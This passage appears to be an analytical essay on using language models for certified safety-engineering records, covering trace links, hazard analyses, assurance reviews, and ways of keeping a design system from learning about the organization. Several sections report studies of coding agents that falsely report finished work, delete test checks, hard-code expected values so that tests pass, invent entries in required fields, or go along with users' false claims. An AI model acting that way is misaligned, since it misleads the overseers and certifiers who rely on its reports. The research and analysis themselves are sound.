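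For each pair of requirements, Niu and colleagues' method finds similar pairs that engineers have already labelled as valid or invalid links, then prompts the model to judge the new pair using these as examples. After comparing 13 models, they reported an accuracy of 98.87 per cent on 2,132 pairs, or about 24 wrong verdicts. On wording unlike the examples, accuracy was 97.13 per cent. The method also recovered 502 missing links with 85.5 per cent correctness, so roughly one suggestion in seven was wrong.

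These are good results for a narrow task. All the requirements came from one system and each followed one of four wording patterns, so close examples were easy to find. At the same error rate, a project with 10,000 links would receive about 113 wrong verdicts, and nothing would distinguish them from the correct ones.

A related task is to check whether the low-level requirements together cover everything in the high-level ones. *Working Document* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025), a survey of 94 papers, describes an experiment with the older model GPT-3.5. The model correctly identified full coverage in four of five data sets and detected 99.7 per cent of the gaps that researchers created by removing a low-level requirement. A missing requirement is probably easier to detect than one that is present but slightly wrong.

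Some trace links lead to conversations. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) had models link the goals of the Rust programming language project to discussions on Zulip, a chat service, and had people check the links. A system doing this reads what contributors argued for and objected to, and could use it to build a model of those contributors. The automotive task, by contrast, involved only signals, messages and fault codes.

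### Tests

Coding agents, language models that can edit files and run commands, write tests that look much like those people write. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared three agents' tests with the human-written tests for the same projects. Between 8 and 14 per cent of the agents' tests were vacuous, meaning roughly that they checked nothing of substance, compared with 11 per cent of the human-written ones. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents' tests also overlapped with each other less than the human-written ones did.

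A test can check something real and still reflect its writer's misunderstanding. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to software in stages and then ran hidden tests on each stage. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8 per cent of stages. Of those stages, 52.7 per cent passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4 per cent of all stages, so work that passed the agents' own tests was only slightly more likely to be correct than work overall.

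Among stages where the agent's own tests passed, 28.7 per cent were wrong if the previous stage had passed the hidden tests. The figure rose to 75.5 per cent if the previous stage had failed them, because agents rarely noticed their earlier errors before building on them. In 239 failed stages, the agent's tests had touched every stated criterion and the agent was not building on an earlier failure. More than half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification, which is the kind of mistake DO-178C's independence rule exists to catch.

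Giving the agent somebody else's tests creates another problem. In *Building to the Test* (2026), an agent had to write a software library. With the tests available, it put the expected values into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Without the tests, it built too little of the library. Trace data for the work done with the tests could still link every requirement to a passing test, so a program that checks for missing links would find no fault.

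None of the software projects in these experiments had to meet a safety standard. *Automating a Complete Software Test Process Using LLMs* (2025) is closer to certified work. It describes a largely manual test process in the automotive industry and automates it with language models for selected steps and conventional programs for the rest.

### Hazard analyses

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on ISO 26262 hazard analyses from industrial projects. The full collection has 3,000 cases, and 1,000 of them formed the test set. In every case, the malfunction is that the vehicle produces drive force when it should not. The model receives eleven fields, including the manoeuvre, weather, speeds and positions of other road users. It must then describe the hazard and give the three ratings that determine the ASIL.

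The main measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision and recall for each class and averages the classes equally, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the commonest rating. Wu and colleagues ran each model with two styles of prompt, which makes 18 set-ups, and compared them with a short list of hand-written rules:

| Rating | Best model | Hand-written rules | Set-ups that scored below the rules |
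|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | None |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The best score for controllability, the rating that depends on how people react, was lower than the best score for any other rating. In one case, a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 kilometres per hour. The engineers rated controllability C1 because there was room to react, but the model rated it C3, and that one error raised the result from ASIL B to ASIL D.

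Underrating a hazard is more dangerous than overrating it because it removes safety requirements. Across the nine models, 14.9 per cent of the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A to C were classified as needing only ordinary quality management. The share rose to 41.0 per cent when the prompt asked the models to write out their reasoning first.

The written descriptions were uneven too. With the shorter prompt, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the persons at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to harm was 0.200. A language model marked the descriptions, and its marks agreed well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. Some of the low scores may still be unfair. In one example of an omission, the engineers' description mentions a downhill road that is not in the scenario printed with it.

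Human disagreement can't explain results this low. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the ratings, although they were reviewing existing answers, which makes agreement easier. The test covered only one malfunction, so it can't show how the models would do on other hazards.

### Assurance arguments and their review

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for evidence that language models can help with assurance arguments and found 14 works on the subject (*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, 2025). Seven proposed using the models to generate arguments, six to generate "defeaters" (reasons an argument might fail), and four to translate arguments into formal logic. Some works proposed more than one use, and only eight described a study of how well the idea worked.

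Four of the works tested a model's knowledge of the notation for arguments, and the answers are in online manuals. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something a person had written. In one of these, a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and human raters judged that it had completely identified more than half of them. But the examples in such studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating their training data. The examples were also small and academic, and they lacked most of what a real safety assessment contains.

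Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had demonstrated that the idea works. Their conclusion is about missing evidence, and it concerns models that have since been replaced. Their objection about models reproducing published examples applies at least as strongly to newer models, which were probably trained on more of them. They also noted that supervising a model's argument is a different task from writing one, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They suggested comparing this approach with giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters, which would be much cheaper.

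Later in 2025, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues studied reviewing in *LLMs as Judges*. They wrote established review criteria as formal rules, put the rules into prompts and had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, automotive engineering and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real faults, but they also invented some and wrote comments too general to be useful, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still needed. Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. These scores don't measure the share of known faults that a review finds, which a developer would need to know before relying on a model as a reviewer.

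Reviewing models can also trust a record too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models whether the documents cited in an answer were still in force. The documents were the published specifications of internet protocols, and the record listed which ones had replaced which. With a correct record, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then removed the relevant entry from the record in 24 cases:

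| Model | Faults found from the texts alone | Faults found with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models could find most of these faults by reading, but found far fewer when a record contained no sign of them. The sample is small, but the drop recurred with a second set of removed entries. A compliance file consists largely of such records, and change records can be incomplete. A developer who uses a model to check that every cited version is current should therefore also run the check without the record and compare the answers.

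### Documents made from technical information alone

Most of the tasks in these experiments required no facts about the organization that did the work:

| Task | Study | What the model received | Facts about the organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace links between requirements | Niu and colleagues | Requirement texts and labelled pairs | None needed |
| Trace links to discussions | *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* | Project goals, issues and chat messages | Contributors' messages are part of the material |
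| Code and tests | *FeatureArc* | Existing software and features to add | None needed |
| Hazard analysis | Wu and colleagues | Driving scenario and three solved examples | None needed, and project and supplier names removed |
| Review of assurance cases | Yu and colleagues | The argument and the review criteria | None needed to apply the criteria |
| Check for outdated documents | Shah and colleagues | Document texts, with or without a record of replacements | None needed |

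The hazard analysis needs some knowledge of drivers, but none of the people who will write or assess the compliance file.

These experiments show what information the tasks require, but not how a system without a model of people would perform, because every system tested was a general language model that had learned about people from its training text. That knowledge may have helped with the wording of requirements or the behaviour of drivers, but nobody has measured how much.

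### Plans, competence and quality assurance records

*Agile V* (2026) comes closest to testing process records. In it, AI agents carried out a small engineering project with eight requirements and 54 tests, and one of them wrote the records for an audit: a requirements specification, a traceability matrix, a test log, an account of the reasons for decisions, a risk register and a validation summary. People gave six prompts per cycle of work. The standard was ISO 9001, which covers quality management in general.

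*Agile V* counts this as a success because the agent produced all six types of document. That criterion does not test whether the documents were accurate or whether an outside auditor would accept them. The agents had made many of the decisions themselves, which makes this the easiest kind of decision record to write. None of the six documents is a competence record or a quality assurance record.

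In aviation, *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (2025) describes two tools that produce DO-178C's requirements document and configuration index by filling in a template with content from the project's files. They generate new versions at the end of each period of work. The configuration index is process evidence, and a tool can fill it in from files without predicting what the text should be.

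Other publications propose wider uses but do not test them. Seres lists planning, configuration management and process assurance among the activities that language models can at least partly automate today. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting a model to a database that links each requirement, through its implementation and verification, to a clause of the standard. The model would draft safety documents from recorded facts, which should lead it to invent less, but the paper leaves the experiments to future work. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) sorts possible uses by how independently the model works, how much harm an error could do and how easily people can inspect the output. It warns that engineers may reject useful tools as well as rely on bad ones.

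Two requirements contain most of what a model needs to judge whether they match, so good results with trace links are a poor guide to how well it writes quality assurance plans or competence records. A quality assurance plan is accurate only if it describes how a particular company works, but a model can write a convincing one based on other plans without knowing anything about the company. Similarly, a model can write a convincing competence record without knowing anything about the engineer it describes. Until somebody tests these documents, developers have no published error rate to help them decide how closely to check them.

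### When a required fact is missing

If a change record needs an approval and the model has no information about one, the model could leave the field blank, ask somebody or invent an entry. Nobody seems to have tested this with compliance records, but *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested the same situation with other forms.

Each model read a social media post that showed how many replies it had received but none of their text. It then had to report what people were saying. In one version it answered in ordinary sentences, in another it filled in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and in a third every field required an answer. Any definite description of the replies was an invention. These are the percentages of answers that contained one:

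| Model | Ordinary sentences | Form with a way out | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine smaller open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented information unless the form left no room for an honest answer. Haiku always refused to fill in this strict form, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. When the form included a way to avoid inventing an answer, GPT-5.5 stopped inventing them and Opus nearly stopped, but most of the other models did not use it. An instruction not to guess worked well when the models wrote ordinary sentences, but it made no difference to GPT-5.5 and three of the open models when the form required an answer.

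The type of field also mattered. In another experiment, the models filled in forms about customer support calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose the customer's mood from a fixed list in all 20 trials, usually inferring it from details such as the call's priority. When the form asked for a quotation, it never invented one, and instead wrote that none was available. If the same pattern holds for change records, a model might write "not supplied" in the approver's name field and still select "yes" beside "independent review completed".

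The Claude models invented nothing about the customers, although Sonnet had usually invented the replies to the posts. A model's behavior on one kind of form is therefore weak evidence of its behavior on another. The material was also artificial, and a second language model judged the prose answers. A developer can get better evidence by removing names, dates and approvals from old change records and counting how many the model makes up. The test should also include some complete records, since a model that refused every form would otherwise appear perfect.

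Usman found that when Opus had no transcript, it returned a short structured message with the status "insufficient data" and a reason. This was especially useful because a program could detect the message and pass it to a person.

Agents working on longer tasks rarely ask for help. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents asked a person for a decision in 15 of 504 steps, or about 3 per cent. The figure does not show how often they should have asked.

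Written rules are another possible safeguard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives a hazard-analysis model rules against inventing standards or technical terms. The model must flag every cited standard for checking, state its confidence in each hazard, and never present its analysis as ready for certification. Usman's result suggests testing such rules with the exact form the model will fill in, because a required field may override them.

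### False reports of finished work

An agent may also report work it has not done. All the measured cases come from ordinary software or artificial tasks. The lack of cases from certified projects is weak evidence that such false reports do not occur there, because companies rarely publish compliance files.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found confirmed cases in which an agent claimed its work was complete although the result passed none of the hidden tests. It also looked for test tampering and found that agents deleted 101 result-checking lines from existing test files but never marked a test to be skipped. It found no case in which the agent's version passed its tests while the original tests failed.

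*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a program that detects false reports by comparing an agent's closing message with its command log. The program flags any run in which the agent claimed that tests had passed without running them. The paper also reports tests of 14 combinations of model and software on six small tasks, each run three times. The agents rarely took a shortcut and reported the job as finished. Most combinations never did so in 12 attempts, while OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice.

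Pressure from a user had a much larger effect. In some tasks, the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In all six replies, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the false claim without mentioning the contradiction, which Claude Code and three of the other models never did. A manager who insists that a review took place when the records show none would put a model in a similar position. If the model went along, the entry in the compliance file would be false even though the model had not made up the claim.

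## Dividing the work so that the design system sees no organization

People or other software can fill in most fields that need facts about people. A developer could therefore divide the work three ways: the design system supplies the technical content, an ordinary program connected to the staff database adds names, roles and dates, and people make the decisions and sign for them. Even if this division covers every field, the design system may still learn about the organization from the technical material it receives and from its training.

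### Forty-two fields

The change to the fire alarm's sensor driver, which shortens the interval between readings to less than 100 milliseconds, can serve as an example. Assume that the software is Level C, so the same system may write the function and its test, and that the company has its own rule that reviewers must come from another team. A small file for this change might contain the following fields, separated by semicolons:

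| Document | Design system | Staff database | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Identifier; version; text; link to parent | Author | |
| Function | Identifier; version; code; link to requirement | Author | |
| Test | Identifier; version; inputs with expected results; link to requirement; result | Author | |
| Review record | Item under review; questions to check | Reviewer; date | Findings; verdict |
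| Change record | Item; version; reason; impact | Author; date | Approver |
| Competence record | Skills the review requires | Name; qualifications; courses; previous posts | Fitness for this task |
| Plan | Activities in order; documents to produce; methods and tools | Reporting line of quality assurance | Person responsible for each activity; time allowed; approval |
| **Number of fields** | **23** | **12** | **7** |

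The design system fills just over half of the 42 fields. The exact share means little, because another company's forms would divide the same information differently. At Levels A and B, another engineer would have to supply the test.

The author in these records is the engineer who gave the design system the task. The program can take that name from the engineer's account and join it to the technical entries by identifier and version number. The form that the design system receives should leave out the personal fields, because some models in Usman's experiments invented an answer when a form required one.

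### Waiting for people

All seven fields in the last column depend on something the design system has written. A manager cannot appoint people to activities until the plan lists those activities, or judge a reviewer's fitness before knowing which skills the review requires. The dates of the review and the change decision must also be filled in later, for a total of nine fields. The program could fill in the other ten database fields at any time.

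Some of these nine fields come before the end. The design system drafts the plan and waits for approval before it starts development. It also waits for approval of the change request before it alters the driver. After making the change, it submits the new version for review, receives the findings and corrects any faults.

The design system has to receive a response at each of these points. For the plan and the change request, "approved" or "rejected" with a technical reason is enough. Review findings contain more information. A single finding, such as "The driver waits 130 milliseconds when the processor is busy", is a fact about the software, but several hundred findings would also show which faults reviewers notice and which they let through. A developer can limit what the system learns about reviewers by clearing its memory between tasks and not training it on the findings.

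### A component split between two suppliers

Some technical choices depend on organizational facts. The sensor driver and the filter that waits for two high readings could easily be one component, but if the company has hired a different supplier to build each, they have to be two, with a fixed interface between them.

The company can pass this on as a technical constraint: "The driver and the filter must be separate components that exchange only numbered readings." The design system can then define the interface and include message time in the alarm's delay without knowing that the suppliers exist. But the split is a derived requirement, so it needs a stated reason. The true reason is the contract, which a person has to enter in a 43rd field after the design system has finished.

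Hiding the reason for the split prevents the design system from suggesting its removal if both contracts later go to the same supplier and the split no longer serves a purpose. It also prevents the system from pointing out at the start that giving both parts to one supplier would make the alarm faster. Somebody who knows about the contracts therefore has to review such constraints whenever the organization changes.

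A system that knows how companies work could also guess from the constraint that two organizations are involved, since there is no technical reason for the split.

### Rebuilding teams from yes-or-no answers

A design system that helps choose reviewers can learn much more. The independence checks compare labels, so the system could propose a reviewer by number and receive only "yes" or "no". Each answer reveals very little, but the system can combine the answers to work out which people are on the same team.

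Take six people, A to F, and ask of each pair whether one may review the other's work. Six people form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Under the company's rule, "no" means that both belong to the same team:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | | | | No | Yes |
| E | | | | | Yes |

Joining every pair that received a "no" puts A, B and C on one team, D and E on another, and F alone. There are 203 ways to divide six people into teams, and only this one fits the answers.

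Computer scientists study this as the problem of sorting items into groups. *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (2025) notes that asking about all pairs at once always reveals the grouping. Fewer questions are often enough. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) proves that one pair can be left out if the number of groups is known, so six people would require 14 answers instead of 15.

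Someone who can choose each question after hearing the last answer can save many more questions by comparing each new person with one member of every team found so far. In the example, B, C and D each need one comparison, with A, and E and F each need two, with A and D, for a total of seven questions. Six people in six different teams would still take all 15. In general, *n* people in *k* teams need about *n* × *k* questions, so 60 people in eight teams would take at most 480, although they form 1,770 pairs.

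The standard version of the problem assumes that the groups stay fixed while the questions are asked, as *Randomized Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Near Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) specifies, but in real organizations people change teams and may belong to two at once. *Same-Cluster Querying for Overlapping Clusters* (2019) deals with the second case by looking for sets of people in which every pair shares a team. Overlapping teams are harder to reconstruct because an outsider who shares some other team with each member can look like a member. These complications slow the process, but a system that handles thousands of reviews would have plenty of answers to work with.

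Comparing two labels is grade 2 work, but a system that remembers enough of the results acquires grade 3 knowledge, because it knows who works with whom. Replacing names with numbers does not prevent this. If the system also sees which components each numbered person worked on, it can tell what each team does.

A separate program should therefore assign reviewers out of the design system's sight. The design system gives it the identifier and version of the finished item. The program finds everyone who has worked on the item, excludes them and their teammates, checks the competence records and picks a reviewer at random from those who remain. It returns the technical findings without a name or number. It does not report rejected candidates, since each rejection would reveal something about the organization.

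### Conway's law

The structure of the software is a second source of information. In April 1968 *Datamation* published an article in which the programmer Melvin Conway claimed that any organization that designs a system will produce a design that copies its own communication structure. The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because he had not proved the claim, which Fred Brooks later called "Conway's Law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*. *How do committees invent?* (2022), a summary of the article's main points, includes Conway's argument that organizing a design team already settles some design decisions, because nobody can effectively pursue a design that requires communication between people who have no way to communicate. The two suppliers are an example, since the contracts settled the division between driver and filter before anyone designed either.

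MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested the claim on pairs of software products that do the same job. One product in each pair came from a large open-source community, whose volunteers worked for many organizations in many countries. The other came from a small, close team, usually in a company. If the claim is right, the parts of the volunteers' software should depend less on each other than the parts of the team's software do.

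MacCormack and colleagues measured this by recording which source files call functions in which others, then following the chains of calls. In their example, file A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. A change to F can affect E directly, and C and A indirectly. Counting each file as dependent on itself, 15 of the 36 possible dependencies exist, or about 42 per cent. They call this share the propagation cost, which is the average proportion of the files that a change to one file could affect.

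| Type of product | Open-source community | Propagation cost | Close team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (smaller version) | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
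| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The open-source product had the lower propagation cost for all five types of product. If the organization made no difference, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). Gnumeric, the open-source product with the highest propagation cost, also had by far the fewest contributors, 19 compared with 138 for GnuCash.

The evidence is good for such a small sample, but the products were not randomly selected. Companies rarely show their source code to researchers, so for some of the commercial products MacCormack and colleagues had to use the first version released after the company opened the code. The two kinds of organization also differ in more than how closely people work together. Volunteers may choose a modular design because it lets them contribute without understanding the whole program.

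Later research found that the link depends on certain conditions. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* studied 100 components at three air-conditioning companies and found that companies shared less information with the suppliers of loosely connected components if the components' designs were stable. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* (2017) found that product and organization match less well in innovative work, because engineers misjudge which technical dependencies matter.

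To learn about an organization from its software, a design system would have to reason in the opposite direction, from structure to people. The results support only rough guesses. A propagation cost of 47 per cent suggests a close team but does not show who belongs to it or what they will approve. These guesses are also more reliable for old code than for new code. When the design system chooses the components, their structure mostly reflects its own technical reasoning, apart from constraints such as the supplier split.

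A design that ignores the organization may slow down the people who build it. MacCormack and colleagues cite an earlier study of a software project in which tasks went faster when team members' pattern of communication matched the dependencies between components. If a design cuts across the existing teams, managers have to reorganize the teams or accept more coordination between them.

### Recognizing authors from text and code

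Old code and documents also contain traces of the individuals who wrote them. Deleting the author field does not remove a programmer's habits in naming variables or a reviewer's favourite phrases.

Researchers have tried to identify programmers this way for security and plagiarism cases. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) collected 26,355 samples of C++ by 500 authors and 55,267 samples of Java by 686 authors from GitHub. A language model cannot take in samples from so many people at once, so the method runs a tournament where the model compares a few candidates at a time. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) found only a weak correlation, 0.17, between the number of samples from an author and the accuracy of identification. Snippet length and the distinctiveness of the author's style mattered more.

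AI-written code has a recognizable style too. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) identified the language model that wrote a C program, with accuracy of up to 97.56 per cent between two related models and up to 95.40 per cent among several. Identifying the model reveals little about the engineers, and having a model draft the code may hide their styles.

In the newest measurements, which concern ordinary prose, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026, *Frontier models need only one text*) gave models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples of the author's writing. One collection, unusually close to a file of review records, contains 15,136 reviews by 3,342 anonymous reviewers of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever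 been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for 5 per cent.

Other results show what the models rely on:

- **Familiarity:** When Fable 5.2 had said that it did not know an ICML reviewer's name at all, it identified none of that person's reviews. For reviewers it claimed to know well, it identified 76 per cent.
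- **Length:** It identified 14 per cent of the stories shorter than 500 words and 43 per cent of those longer than 4,000.
- **Subject and activity:** It named the user behind 79 per cent of comments on a Reddit forum about C++, but only 13 per cent on one about anthropology. Across the forums studied, it identified 69 per cent of comments by users with more than 500 recent posts and 2 per cent by users with none.

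Unlike academic reviewers, most engineers in an avionics company don't publish much under their own names, so a general model probably couldn't name most of them from a review comment. The exceptions would be people active in public programming forums. The risk of identification grows if the company trains the model on its own archive of signed reviews, because that would make the model familiar with the engineers' writing. Nobody seems to have tested this with company records.

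A model may also infer personal details without recognizing the writer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of this ability, and found that the usual ways of anonymizing text did not prevent it. *SPARC* (2026) reports that the study's data came from 520 real Reddit profiles labelled with eight personal attributes. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that models infer gender more accurately than age range, city or occupation, because gender has fewer possible answers.

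These inferences can be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes how six leading models misjudged a writer's age and reported misleading levels of confidence. But wrong guesses are hardly better than correct ones for a developer who doesn't want the system to model people at all.

Rewriting a text only partly hides who wrote it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style. On a separate set of private reviews, the two models' accuracy at identifying authors fell from about 41 per cent to about 15 per cent. Some authors could still be identified from the content. A company can remove more clues to authorship by replacing free text with fixed fields. A finding such as "CODE-1, line 40, interval 130 milliseconds, limit 100" leaves little room for style, though reviewers would need another way to report faults that do not fit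 the form.

### What a general language model already knows

These measures withhold facts about one organization but do not remove what a general language model learned about people from its training text. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a test of judgement in social situations in which three of five chatbots did significantly better than 276 people at proposing suitable behaviour. Such a model does not need an assessor's name to predict that a confident, well-organized explanation will be better received than a hesitant one.

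Removing general knowledge would require changing the training data. The most detailed public experiment with this approach concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models without knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable values) from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They used all the data for one model and filtered versions for others.

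The filter worked in up to two steps. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the stricter version, it removed all of these, 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final training stage and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

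The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged possible answers to dangerous biology questions one at a time. They did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, where models can sometimes guess from the wording of the options. Their general abilities did not measurably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models that had received safety training after pretraining.

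But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it. They did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, in which each prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics prevented this, but the method failed when the researchers combined open-book prompts with further training on the missing text.

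Filtering a design system's training data cannot replace the division of fields, because even a system trained without any text about organizations could probably use an organization chart that somebody put in its prompt. The company would have to keep such material out of every task, including attached emails and meeting notes.

Filtering out knowledge of people would also be harder than filtering out biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. A filter might therefore remove facts about who reports to whom, but knowledge of how people react to criticism or good news is spread through novels, news and forum posts, and removing all of it might leave too little text to learn a language from. No one seems to have published an attempt to train a capable engineering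 model this way.

A model may also learn part of a withheld skill from the rest of its data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check. When these models were first given a check, the legal reply they rated highest was the move played in 65 to 68 per cent of games, against 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on all games. The gap was larger for the rule that a player must answer a check. A model that was shown games with checks but never trained on the replies gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 per cent for a fully trained model.

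Filtering has different effects on what a model can do and on how easily it can learn more. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models of different sizes. The filter became more effective as the models grew, and the largest performed on medical text like an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. But Marosi and Antal found that better models regain a missing skill more easily. Once they returned the missing chess examples, the models reached the target with less than 1 per cent of the data that a new model would have needed, or up to 7.5 per cent counting a warm-up period without those examples. Models of up to 7 billion parameters that had seen little or no Rust, a programming language, also learned it with relatively little data.

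Developers can make relearning harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge during training as well as filtering the text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. Nobody has shown that this method works for knowledge as widespread as knowledge of people.

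Text for relearning is also easier to get when the subject is people. O'Brien and colleagues expected finding suitable data to be the main obstacle for anyone trying to restore knowledge of dangerous biology, since the documents and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Text about people costs almost nothing. A company that wanted its design system to write in the house style might train it on ten years of review comments and managers' decisions, and so restore much of the knowledge that the filter had kept out.
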